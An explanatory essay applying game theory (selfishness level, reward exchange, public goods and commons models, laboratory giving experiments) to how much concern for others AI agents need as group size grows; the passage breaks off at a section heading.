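# How Much Concern for Others AI Agents Need as Their Numbers Grow

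## How concern for others is measured

AI agents are programs that act on behalf of a person or an organisation, such as by booking, buying, writing code or querying other software. When many of them use the same road network, computing service or pot of money, each can often do better for its own user by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. One remedy is to build agents that give some weight to everyone else's interests. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to calculate how much weight is enough and whether that amount rises or falls as the number of agents grows.

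Suppose ten people's assistants share a rate-limited service that handles five requests a second and picks them by lottery when more arrive. If each assistant sends its request once in the same second, every user has a 50% chance of an answer. An assistant that sends two copies raises its own user's chance to about 73% and lowers each of the other nine users' chances to a little over 45%. So every assistant has a reason to send two. If all ten do, each user's chance falls to just under 45%, because some of the five places go to duplicates.

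Researchers already work with set-ups close to this one. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent runs one client's jobs through services that reject excess requests by lottery, and is told to finish as many of them on time as it can. Those groups used too little of the capacity, so overload isn't the only possible failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for calling another program. Each agent uses credits whenever a call helps its own task, and none has an incentive to conserve them.

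How much would each assistant have to care about the other nine users before it stopped sending duplicates? Would the answer change if there were a thousand assistants?

### The basic terms

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no single player would gain by changing its own action. Ten assistants all sending two copies is a Nash equilibrium, because an assistant that went back to one copy while the rest kept sending two would cut its user's chance from 45% to 26%. The social optimum is the combination with the highest total payoff. In this game, it is every assistant sending one copy, which serves five users a second instead of about 4.5.

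In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting (here, by doubling up), but all of them prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting. The harm is usually measured by the price of anarchy, which is how many times worse the worst equilibrium is than the social optimum. For the ten assistants it is 5 divided by 4.47, or about 1.12. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) computes it from the players' actual costs even when the players care about one another, because the aim is to measure how the system performs rather than how the players feel about it.

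### Gain over harm

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the problem to two players. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

Now give each player a prosociality weight, written λ: the weight it puts on each other agent's payoff relative to its own. At λ = 0 it is selfish, and at λ = 1 it counts everyone equally. A player whose partner cooperates then compares two numbers:

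- cooperating is worth 2 + 2λ, its own 2 plus λ times the partner's 2;
- defecting is worth 3 + 0λ, its own 3 plus λ times nothing.

Cooperation holds up when 2 + 2λ is at least 3, so λ must be at least 1/2. The defector would gain 1 and the partner would lose 2, and 1/2 is simply the one divided by the other. This gives the rule on which nearly everything later depends:

**λ\* = the defector's private gain ÷ the harm to all others combined**

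The required weight λ\* is the smallest λ at which no agent gains by departing from the best collective outcome. With more than two agents, the harm from a departure is the total harm to all the other agents. If an agent could gain by departing in several ways, the one with the largest ratio of gain to harm determines the required weight.

Among the ten assistants, the one that doubles up raises its own user's chance of service by 5/22 (about 23 percentage points), while each of the other nine loses 1/22, for a combined harm of 9/22. The required weight is therefore 5/9, or about 0.56, which means an assistant would have to value a stranger's chance of service a bit more than half as much as its own user's.

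Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proved the general version. They add a multiple α of total welfare to each player's payoff and look for the smallest α that turns a social optimum into a Nash equilibrium. They call that number the selfishness level of the game. To find it they compute what they call the appeal factor of each profitable departure from the optimum, which is the departing player's gain divided by the resulting loss in *total* welfare. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor. (If there are several social optima, they use the one that gives the smallest answer, and they count only "stable" optima, where no player can gain by moving alone to another optimum.)

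The appeal factor and the gain-over-harm ratio differ only in the denominator. If the defector gains g and the others lose h in total, the gain-over-harm ratio is g/h. Total welfare falls by h − g, so the appeal factor is g/(h − g). In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects gains 1 and lowers total welfare from 4 to 3, so the appeal factor is 1/1 and the selfishness level is 1. This is the same requirement as λ\* = 1/2 on a different scale.

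A departure from a social optimum can never raise total welfare, so h is never smaller than g and λ\* never exceeds 1. An agent with λ = 1 maximises total welfare, so it has no reason to leave a social optimum. On the α scale, λ = 1 corresponds to infinity. An infinite selfishness level, which Apt and Schäfer report for one standard model of a shared resource, therefore means that agents must give others' welfare the same weight as their own.

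#### What more agents do to the ratio

How λ\* changes with the number of agents n depends on how the gain and the harm each change. If the service's capacity stays at half the number of assistants as both grow, the gain from doubling up settles near 25 percentage points. The harm to each other user shrinks towards zero and becomes too small to notice (about half a point when n = 100), but there are more users to harm, and the total settles near 50 points. The required concern, λ\*, therefore barely changes. It equals n/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.56 for ten assistants, 0.505 for a hundred, and never below a half.

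In other games, one agent's defection harms every other agent by the same amount however many there are, so the total harm grows with each new agent and λ\* falls roughly as 1/n. If the total harm instead shrinks until it only just exceeds the defector's gain, λ\* rises towards 1.

No general law relates the number of players, n, to the concern for others they need. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any function f(n), some family of games has f(n) as its selfishness level. In their construction, everybody gets 0 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets f(n), and the others split a loss of f(n) + 1 equally. Total welfare falls by 1, so the appeal factor is f(n). If f(n) = n, the required weight is n/(n + 1), which rises toward 1 as the group grows. If f(n) = 1/n, it is 1/(n + 1), which falls toward 0. A claim that cooperation gets harder or easier with numbers is therefore a claim about one kind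 of game, and it must be justified by that game's payoffs.

#### What the required weight leaves out

λ\* is a different quantity from the price of anarchy, and knowing one tells you very little about the other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the price of anarchy is 4/2 = 2. Lower the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 0.1 and it jumps to 20, but λ\* stays at 1/2, because the temptation to leave mutual cooperation hasn't changed. Apt and Schäfer show that the independence is complete for a close relative, the price of stability, which compares the optimum with the *best* equilibrium: any finite positive selfishness level can occur together with any price of stability above 1. A disastrous equilibrium may need only a little concern to avoid, and a mildly wasteful one may need a lot.

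Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the selfishness level. Rescaling only one agent's payoffs does change it, so the calculation assumes that a unit of payoff means the same thing for every agent. This assumption seems reasonable when payoffs are chances of getting a request through. When assistants have users who want quite different things, someone has to decide how much a unit of one assistant's payoff is worth relative to a unit of another's.

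The bigger gap is that reaching λ\* guarantees that the best outcome is an equilibrium but doesn't rule out worse ones. Suppose two agents each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is already an equilibrium among selfish agents, so λ\* = 0. But both choosing B is also an equilibrium, since neither agent can improve anything by switching alone. Concern for each other changes what the agents want, but no amount of it removes this equilibrium or helps either agent predict what the other will choose.

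### Different ways of writing the same concern

The literature has at least six formulas for an agent that cares about others. Nearly all of them put some weight on the agent's own payoff and a smaller weight on each other agent's payoff, with the same weight for every other agent. Dividing the weight on one other agent by the weight on oneself gives λ, and all the conversions come from this step.

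When an agent adds α times total welfare to its own payoff, it counts its own payoff 1 + α times and every other agent's α times, because total welfare includes its own payoff. This gives λ = α/(1 + α). For the prisoner's dilemma, α = 1 correctly converts to λ = 1/2.

Another approach puts a weight β on average welfare and 1 − β on the agent's own payoff. Apt and Schäfer trace this model to work by Po-An Chen and David Kempe in 2008. Because the model uses average welfare, converting β to a weight on total welfare depends on the number of agents, n.

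Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, start from payments rather than feelings. Under their scheme, reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. It therefore receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other agent's reward, so λ = (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)). An agent has the same incentive whether it cares about the others or a contract pays it when they do well. If s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal share of the total reward, and λ = 1.

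| Form of concern | What the agent maximises | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on total welfare (Apt and Schäfer) | own payoff + α × total | α/(1 + α) |
| Mix of own payoff and total welfare (Chen and colleagues) | (1 − γ) × own + γ × total | γ |
| Mix of own payoff and the others' sum | (1 − δ) × own + δ × sum of the others | δ/(1 − δ) |
| Mix of own payoff and average welfare | (1 − β) × own + β × average | β/(n − (n − 1)β) |
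| Share of reward kept (Willis and colleagues) | s × own + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others | (1 − s)/(s(n − 1)) |

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), the same four researchers choose their settings by the ratio of the reward an agent keeps to the reward it receives from each co-player. This ratio is 1/λ, so their range from 20:1 to 1:1 corresponds to λ = 0.05 to λ = 1.

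The papers use the same letters for different quantities. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers can compute the minimum prosociality an interaction requires, and calls that quantity λ. But this λ multiplies total welfare, so it is the table's α. Chen and colleagues use α for the table's γ, which equals the table's λ. For example, Huang and colleagues estimate a weight of at least 4.10 for the language model GPT-4o from its play in simple two-player games. Read as the table's λ, 4.10 would mean that the model values a stranger about four times as much as itself. The correct conversion gives a λ of at least 4.10/5.10, or about 0.80, which means the model is generous but still values itself more than a stranger.

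#### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues use reward exchange to define the self-interest level s\*, the largest share of its own reward an agent can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, while cooperation stays worthwhile. It lies between 1/n and 1, and a *high* value means an easy dilemma, the opposite of λ\* and the selfishness level. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 3, 1 and 0, s\* is 2/3. Putting s = 2/3 and n = 2 into the conversion gives λ = 1/2.

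The match isn't guaranteed, because "worthwhile" here is a stricter condition than the one behind λ\*. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be the best choice *whatever* the others do, whereas a Nash equilibrium only requires it to be best when the others cooperate. In their stag hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Neither agent gains by leaving mutual cooperation, since it would get 3 instead of 4, so λ\* is zero. But an agent that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Making it cooperate even then requires s\* = 2/3, which converts to λ = 1/2.

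The stronger standard is attractive for AI agents that meet as strangers and can't count on one another's good behaviour. But it requires more concern than a group that already cooperates would need, so a converted value of s\* is best read as an upper limit on λ\*.

### Concern per person and total concern

A fixed λ and a fixed s stop being equivalent as soon as the group grows, although they sound like descriptions of the same character trait. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement over whether cooperation gets harder in larger groups.

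In one game from Willis and colleagues, for example, each agent can either defect and keep 1 for itself or cooperate and give the others 3 in total, divided equally among them. The gain from defecting is 1 and the total harm is 3 for any number of agents, so λ\* is 1/3. With these payoffs, their formula for the self-interest level gives s\* = 3/(n + 2). The last column of the table converts the same requirement into a weight on average welfare.

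| Number of agents | Required weight on each other agent (λ\*) | Largest share of reward an agent can keep (s\*) | Required weight on average welfare (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 1/3 | 23% | 85% |
| 101 | 1/3 | 3% | 98% |

The dilemma is as hard for 101 agents as for two when measured by λ\*, but when measured by the share kept, it goes from easy to nearly hopeless, with each of the 101 agents giving away 97% of what it earns. Both columns are correct, because the weight on each other agent stays the same while the total weight on others grows with the number of agents. An agent that puts a weight of 1/3 on each of a hundred others puts 33 times as much weight on them together as it puts on itself.

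If the total is held fixed instead, λ falls as the number of agents grows. An agent that gives half its weight to average welfare has λ = 1/(n + 1). With two agents, λ is 1/3, just enough for this game. With three it is 1/4, which is too little, and with 101 it is about 0.01. The agent itself hasn't changed, but its concern is spread over more people.

Which quantity a real agent would hold constant depends on how developers produce its concern for others, so it can't be derived from the mathematics. An instruction to maximise the group's total payoff means λ = 1 at any size. An instruction to balance the user's interests evenly against those of the group, on one natural reading, fixes β at a half, so the weight on each person shrinks as the group grows. A vaguer instruction to be considerate doesn't obviously fix either one. An agent trained in groups of five might keep the same weight per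 person, the same total weight, or neither when placed in a group of five hundred.

Spreading concern evenly can also make agents give away more than they need to. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only the next agent along, by the full 3. Under equal sharing, s\* is still 3/(n + 2), because most of the reward an agent gives away goes to agents who have no effect on it. Willis and colleagues define a second measure, the general self-interest level, which lets each agent choose who receives its transfers. In the ring, an agent can keep 75% of its reward at any group size, provided the other 25% goes to the one neighbour whose cooperation it depends on. In a version where everyone affects everyone but the effect halves with each step of distance, the share an agent can keep falls as the group grows and then levels off at 3/7, or about 43%. Where harm stays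 local, an agent needs to weigh only the few others it affects, and its total concern need not grow with the population. Choosing recipients does not help in the rate-limited service, because a duplicate request lowers every other user's chances by the same amount.

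## Public goods: the answer depends on how the benefit is shared

An assistant that sends duplicate requests takes something from other users, but in many other dilemmas the temptation is to give too little. Each agent could make a sacrifice to produce something that helps the whole group, but would rather leave the sacrifice to others. Economists call the product a public good, and they call benefiting from it without contributing "free riding". Whether a larger group needs more or less concern for others to prevent free riding depends mainly on whether extra members reduce the benefit each member gets.

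### A benefit that the group divides

Suppose four agents each hold some credits for computing time and can put any number of them into a common pool. The operator doubles the pool and pays it out in equal shares, regardless of who contributed. One contributed credit becomes two, so each agent receives half a credit. The contributor loses half a credit overall, while the other three gain one and a half credits between them. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but a selfish agent contributes nothing.

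An agent that holds back a credit gains 0.5 and costs the others 1.5, so λ\* is 1/3. More generally, if the operator multiplies contributions by r and splits the result among n agents, each credit returns r/n to the agent that contributed it. Holding it back gains that agent 1 − r/n and costs each of the others r/n, which gives:

**λ\* = (n − r) ÷ (r(n − 1))**

This holds for r between 1 and n. Below 1, the pool would destroy value, and at n or above, even a selfish agent would contribute.

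With r = 2, λ\* rises from 0.33 for four agents to 0.44 for ten and 0.495 for a hundred, but never goes past 0.5. Each contributed credit always produces two credits of benefit, but the contributor's own share shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In a very large group, contributing therefore costs an agent nearly one credit and gives the others nearly two, which is why λ\* levels off at 0.5. Apt and Schäfer conclude from their version of the formula that the temptation to free ride grows with the number of players. It does, but the growth is modest and happens mostly while the group is still small.

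The requirement looks much stricter when expressed as the share of its own reward that an agent can keep. In this game that share is r/n, so with r = 2 it falls from 50% for four agents to 20% for ten and 2% for a hundred. But this is the same requirement on a different scale, since keeping 2% and splitting 98% among 99 others is equivalent to a λ of 0.495.

### A benefit that everyone enjoys in full

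Now suppose the agents fill in web forms for their users, and a booking site changes its form. An agent that works out the new form can post a note for the others. Posting the note delays the agent's own user by a minute but later saves every user half a minute, including that one. The note is as useful to the tenth reader as to the first, so adding agents doesn't reduce the benefit to each user.

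Call the return to each person m, here 0.5. An agent that doesn't post gains 1 − m for its own user and costs each of the other n − 1 users m, so:

**λ\* = (1 − m) ÷ (m(n − 1))**

The required weight now falls towards zero as the group grows, while the share of reward that an agent can keep stays at m for any number of agents. With four agents, the note and the doubled pool are the same game, since each returns half a unit per person for every unit contributed. After that they diverge:

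| Number of agents | Doubled pool: λ\* | Doubled pool: share an agent can keep | Shared note: λ\* | Shared note: share an agent can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 20% | 0.11 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.495 | 2% | 0.01 | 50% |

The prisoner's dilemma for many players behaves like the game of posting notes. In the version that Apt and Schäfer analyse, a player who cooperates loses c and gives every other player b, so λ\* = c/(b(n − 1)). With c = 1 and b = 2, λ\* is 1/2 for two players, 1/18 for ten and 1/198 for a hundred. The share that each player can keep is b/(b + c), which is two thirds for these values, however many players there are. When c = 1 − m and b = m, the two games are exactly the same.

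In the doubled pool, full contribution is worth twice as much as no contribution whether there are four agents or a hundred, so the price of anarchy is always 2. With the notes, the price of anarchy is mn, which is 2 for four agents and 50 for a hundred. The hundred agents with the notes therefore lose the most from free riding, but they need the least concern per agent to prevent it.

Many real goods fall in between. Suppose each agent's return is one divided by the square root of the group's size, so that it is 0.5 for four agents and 0.1 for a hundred. Then λ\* falls from 0.33 to 0.09, so each agent needs less concern for any one other agent. But it needs more concern for the others in total, and the share it can keep for itself falls from 50% to 10%. As a rule of thumb, when each agent's return is small, λ\* is about one divided by the total benefit from a unit of contribution, so adding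 agents lowers λ\* only if they increase that total.

All these games are linear, meaning that each additional contribution takes the same amount from the contributor and produces the same benefit however much the others have contributed. (Goods that need a minimum number of contributors don't work like this.) An agent whose λ is above λ\* therefore does best to contribute everything even when nobody else contributes, so a group of such agents can't get stuck in a bad equilibrium. An agent whose λ is below λ\* contributes nothing.

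### Groups of up to a hundred people

In most real settings, the return per person falls as a group grows, so the effect of group size is hard to separate from the effect of the lower return. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two in the laboratory with groups of four and ten, and found that larger groups did worse when the return per person fell with size. Ten people is arguably still a small group, so Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of up to a hundred.

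The 87 experiments involved 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, a student divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid the student one cent per token, and a group account, which paid every member of the group m cents per token. The return m was 0.30 or 0.75, except in some groups of 40, where it was 0.03. No laboratory could seat the largest groups, so in 77 experiments each round lasted several days. Students in these experiments logged in when they liked and earned up to three extra points on their course average. Each of the other ten experiments took place in a single session and paid cash.

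The formula for λ\* gives these values for their set-ups:

| Group size | λ\* at a return of 0.03 | λ\* at a return of 0.30 | λ\* at a return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not run | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 10 | not run | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 100 | not run | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Giving followed this table surprisingly well. At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave more on average than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, where λ\* is low for every group size, size made no discernible difference. Groups of 40 with a return of 0.03 gave about as little as small groups with a return of 0.30. Despite the difference in size, λ\* is nearly the same for groups of 4 at 0.30 (0.78) and groups of 40 at 0.03 (0.83).

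The data also include a test of the divided benefit. Groups of four with a return of 0.75 and groups of ten with a return of 0.30 both turn each token into three, so the larger group only divides the same total among more people. The groups of ten consistently gave less, as the rise in λ\* from 0.11 to 0.26 would suggest.

The students may not have been weighing each other's earnings. Isaac and colleagues computed almost exactly the numbers in the table, but for a different reason. They asked how many tokens the others must give, on average, for each token a student gives before that student does better than if nobody gave. A token from someone else is worth as much to the student as the student's token is to them, so the answer equals λ\*. Across all the groups, giving was significantly lower where this number was higher. The researchers explained that students give in the hope that others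 will follow, which is easier to sustain when the others don't have to give much.

The correlation can't separate concern from strategy, but the timing of the giving helps distinguish them. Giving usually fell as the rounds went by, and fell more slowly when more rounds remained. In two experiments with 40 rounds, average giving fell from 57.5% of tokens to 6.8%. In one with 60 rounds, it fell from 51% to 19.2%. Students with a fixed λ would have no reason to change how much they give, whereas strategic students have less to gain from encouraging others as the end approaches. But strategy can't explain all the giving either, because a signal in the last round is worthless. In two of the groups of 100, between 15% and 20% of students still put every token into the group account in round ten, the last round.

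The comparison between small and large groups is less reliable because the software recorded a gift of zero whenever a student didn't log in. In groups of four with a return of 0.30, these missed rounds made up as many as 60% of the later decisions, compared with somewhat more than a third in the groups of 100. Absences may therefore explain some of the difference in giving, though students who expect little from the group may also have less reason to log in.

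The extra-credit formula also meant that students lost less by giving in large groups. It scaled each student's earnings by the gap between the most and the least the student could have earned, and this gap widens with group size. At a return of 0.30, a student who gave away every token in every round lost about 1.3 course points in a group of four but only 0.07 in a group of 100. Three cash sessions with groups of 40 avoided this scaling, and students in them gave even more than students in extra-credit groups of the same size. So the high level of giving in large groups is probably real, although three sessions is a small sample.

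Individual behaviour fits the theory less well than the averages do. An agent with a fixed λ should give everything or nothing. Most students did neither in the first round, and many switched between high and low gifts from one round to the next.

### When others' gifts replace one's own

Economists have a well-known argument that altruism supports very little giving in a large population. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) examines a standard model in which people care about their own consumption and the total a charity receives. As the population grows, the fraction of people who give anything shrinks to zero.

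Suppose, for example, that incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each person values a doubling of the charity's funds exactly as much as a doubling of the money they keep. Each person then gives only while they have more money left than the charity has in total. With ten people, the richest four give until the charity has 64 and each of them has 64 left. The other six start with less than 64, so they give nothing.

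| Number of people | Number who give | Fraction who give | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 64 |
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | 96 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 99 |

The charity never collects more than the income of one rich person, however many people join. People are no less altruistic than before, but each is satisfied once the charity is funded, and other people's gifts have already funded it.

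In Andreoni's model, each additional dollar given to the public good adds less value as the total grows, so a gift from someone else makes one's own less worthwhile. In the linear game, every dollar adds the same value, so gifts from others don't affect whether one's own is worth making.

His altruists also differ from agents with a prosociality weight, because they care about the charity's total and not about how the other donors fare. This difference matters a great deal when the donors benefit from the good. Suppose preferences are the same, but everyone has an income of 100 and benefits from the fund. With λ = 0, each person gives 9.1 in a group of ten, 1.0 in a group of a hundred and 0.1 in a group of a thousand. With λ = 0.1, the gifts are 16.0, 9.8 and 9.2. A modest weight on each of the other people keeps gifts from falling towards zero, because each gift helps more people as the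 group grows.

The best outcome here, though, is for everyone to give 50, and only λ = 1 sustains it exactly, whether the group has ten members or a thousand. Near the optimum, a person who gives slightly less gains almost exactly as much as everyone else loses in total, so the ratio of gain to harm is close to 1. The steep fall in λ\* for the shared notes therefore depends on linearity as well as on an undivided benefit. If the thousandth note is worth much less than the first, a tiny λ won't get agents to write the ideal number.

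Andreoni intended his result as an objection to the model of altruism, not as a forecast that charities would fail. He later named National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as examples the model is unlikely to describe. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) reports that most American households give to charity each year and that average giving is nearly 2% of income.

Andreoni's answer, in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), was that people also enjoy the act of giving. He called this a "warm glow" and added it to the model alongside concern for the total. Other people's donations can replace the effect of one's own, but not the satisfaction of giving, so giving can survive in a population of any size. The term is deliberately vague, and Andreoni and Payne call it something of a black box, which might contain sympathy, guilt, social approval or a wish to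 follow norms.

They also describe an experiment in which Crumpler and Grossman tried to isolate the warm glow. Whenever a participant gave money to a charity, the experimenters cut their own donation by the same amount, so the charity received the same total whatever the participant did. 57% of the participants still gave something.

Outside the laboratory, economists look for crowd-out, the amount by which people cut their donations when somebody else gives more. Donors who care only about the total should cut back a lot, while those who give for the warm glow shouldn't cut back at all. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, studied American donations to 125 international relief and development organisations between 1986 and 1992. They chose these organisations because donors were unlikely to benefit from the services themselves.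 They found little crowd-out from either government funding or spending by similar organisations, and concluded that the joy of giving alone motivated each additional dollar.

In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They measured crowd-out in an experiment at low and high levels of giving by others, and found that the warm glow was weak and altruism explained most of the giving. But crowd-out also shrank as others gave more, which would reconcile the two studies. Ribar and Wilhelm show that, under fairly mild assumptions, concern for the total weakens as a motive when many donors have already funded a cause, because another dollar does less good. The warm glow doesn't weaken in this way, so it can be nearly the whole motive for the last dollar given to a large charity even if it is weak in a small experiment.

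Developers could give agents something similar, such as a rule to post a note whenever they work out a changed form. Because the rule doesn't depend on what other agents do, it would keep working in a group of a thousand, but it could also fill the shared log with hundreds of notes about the same form. An agent that weighed the other users' time would have no reason to post a second note.

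## Shared resources: fisheries, pastures and learning agents

When fishing boats share a lake, herders share a pasture or AI agents share a computing budget, each user has a reason to take too much, which is the opposite problem to free riding. Each extra goat leaves less grass for the other herders' goats. Garrett Hardin named this problem the tragedy of the commons in 1968. The harm from taking a little more depends on how much everyone already takes, whereas each contribution in the linear public goods games did the same amount of good however much the others gave. This difference changes how much concern for others the agents need.

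### The standard commons

Suppose n boats fish one lake. Boat i puts in effort xᵢ, and the total effort is X. The catch per unit of effort is 1 − X, which is close to 1 when hardly anyone fishes and falls to zero when X reaches 1. Boat i therefore earns xᵢ(1 − X). Together the boats earn X(1 − X), which is largest when X is 1/2.

A boat that adds a little effort gains 1 − X per extra unit, but it also lowers the catch on the effort it was already putting in, which costs it xᵢ. A selfish boat keeps adding effort until the two are equal. If all n boats do this, each puts in 1/(n + 1), and together they earn this fraction of the best possible total:

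**share of the optimum = 4n ÷ (n + 1)²**

| Number of selfish boats | Total effort (best is 0.50) | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4% |

A boat alone on a lake bears the whole loss from fishing too hard, so it stops at the right point, but one of a hundred boats bears only about a hundredth of that loss. Enlarging the lake in proportion to the number of boats doesn't help. Nothing in the model limits how much one boat can fish, so each boat fishes harder, and the share of the optimum falls exactly as in the table.

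Each selfish boat earns 1/(n + 1)², so doubling a large fleet cuts a boat's earnings to about a quarter. Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, proved that this steep fall doesn't depend on the straight line in the model. In his basic model, the return falls exponentially with total investment and each agent pays a cost per unit, but a typical agent's payoff still shrinks as 1/n². His simulations show the effect with as few as 10 to 20 agents. The result also holds for many other cost functions, but not when economies of scale are strong.

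Gros found that one kind of agent, which he calls an oligarch, escapes this outcome. In one simulation, 18 agents with unit costs of 0.15 or more share the resource. Adding one agent with a unit cost of 0.10 drives three of them out, and by his formula the newcomer earns about seven times as much as its most efficient rival.

A shared resource can survive even when its users are poor. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) study populations whose leaders decide how hard to exploit a shared environment. The resource shrinks as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never runs out.

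### Why the exact optimum needs full concern

Suppose ten boats are fishing at the best total, with an effort of 0.05 each, and one of them adds some more.

| Extra effort | The boat's gain | Harm to the other nine | Gain ÷ harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.0506 | 0.1013 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.0200 | 0.0225 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.0044 | 0.0045 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.000449 | 0.000450 | 0.998 |

The top row shows the most profitable departure, and a λ of 0.5 is enough to deter it. But λ\* depends on the departure with the largest ratio of gain to harm. That ratio rises towards 1 as the extra effort shrinks, so only a boat with λ = 1 has no reason to fish even slightly more.

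When the total is at its maximum, a tiny change in one boat's effort leaves it unchanged. If the change raised the total, the total wouldn't have been at its maximum, and if it lowered the total, a tiny change in the other direction would raise it. So whatever the boat gains, the others together lose. This holds for any number of boats, so λ\* is 1 whether there are two or a million.

The argument requires an interior optimum, meaning one from which agents can move a little in either direction. In the doubled pool of credits, the best outcome was for everyone to contribute everything, so nobody could contribute more and λ\* stayed below a half. Much the same algebra as in the lake applies to drivers on congested roads and to firms choosing how much to produce, though for firms the "best" outcome is best for the sellers, not their customers.

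This is why Apt and Schäfer report an infinite selfishness level for the commons. They correctly interpret this to mean that giving players a share of the total, however large, will not get them to choose a social optimum. But the result is less serious than it sounds, because the temptations that take nearly full concern to resist do almost no damage. For example, a boat that adds 0.01 to its effort lowers the total by only 0.0001, out of 0.25.

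The infinite selfishness level also depends on agents being able to make arbitrarily small changes. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game with finitely many choices has a finite selfishness level as long as it has a stable optimum, which the lake game has. If the ten boats can change their effort only in steps of 0.01, λ\* is 0.98, and with steps of 0.05 it is 0.89.

### How much concern is nearly enough

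A boat with weight λ also counts the harm its effort does to the others. When every boat does this, total effort comes to:

**X = n ÷ (n + 1 + λ(n − 1))**

The next table shows the λ every boat needs for the fleet to reach a given share of the optimum. The figures in this part come from solving the model, not from a published study.

| Target | 2 boats | 10 boats | 100 boats | Limit for very large fleets |
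|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the optimum | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 90% of the optimum | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 99% of the optimum | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The exact optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Settling for 90% roughly halves the concern each boat needs in a large fleet. With that target, a fleet of a hundred boats needs barely more concern per boat than a fleet of ten. A λ of 0.5 is still high, because it means valuing a stranger's catch half as much as one's own.

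A fleet of n boats with weight λ fishes as hard as a smaller fleet of n/(1 + λ(n − 1)) selfish boats. A hundred boats with λ = 0.5 fish about as hard as two selfish ones, so they reach 89% of the optimum. Under reward exchange, the equivalent number of selfish boats is n × s, where s is the share of its own reward that each boat keeps. A fleet reaches 90% of the optimum when it fishes as hard as about 1.9 selfish boats, so each boat can keep 96% of its reward in a fleet of two, 19% in a fleet of ten and 1.9% in a fleet of a hundred.

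A fixed total amount of concern therefore fails as the fleet grows. Suppose each boat cares as much about all the others together as it does about itself, so that s is 1/2. A fleet of any size then fishes like a selfish fleet half as large. Two boats fish like one and reach the optimum. Ten boats fish like five selfish ones and reach 56% of the optimum. A hundred boats fish like fifty selfish ones and reach only 8%, compared with 4% if they were selfish.

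#### When only some agents care

So far every boat has had the same λ. *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2024) models both this case, in which every agent is partly altruistic, and a mixed population, in which some agents cooperate fully and the rest don't cooperate at all. It uses mean field games, which describe populations so large that no single agent has a noticeable effect. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) also studies mixed populations, because over-exploitation is particularly likely when people believe that their own influence is negligible.

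If all hundred boats on the lake have λ = 0.5, they reach 89% of the optimum. If fifty have λ = 1 and fifty have λ = 0, the average concern is the same, but the fleet reaches only 8%. The fifty selfish boats already fish far more than the whole fleet should, so the caring boats stay in port because any effort from them would lower the total further.

Even a few selfish boats greatly reduce the others' catch. If one selfish boat fishes alongside 99 boats with λ = 0.5, total effort hardly changes and the fleet still reaches 89% of the optimum, but the selfish boat takes half of the catch and earns about a hundred times as much as any other boat. With two selfish boats, the other 98 catch nothing. With ten, the fleet's total falls to 33% of the optimum, the same as if the ninety caring boats didn't exist. Protecting the commons therefore requires concern in nearly every agent, and a developer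 who builds it into some agents can't count on other developers to do the same.

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

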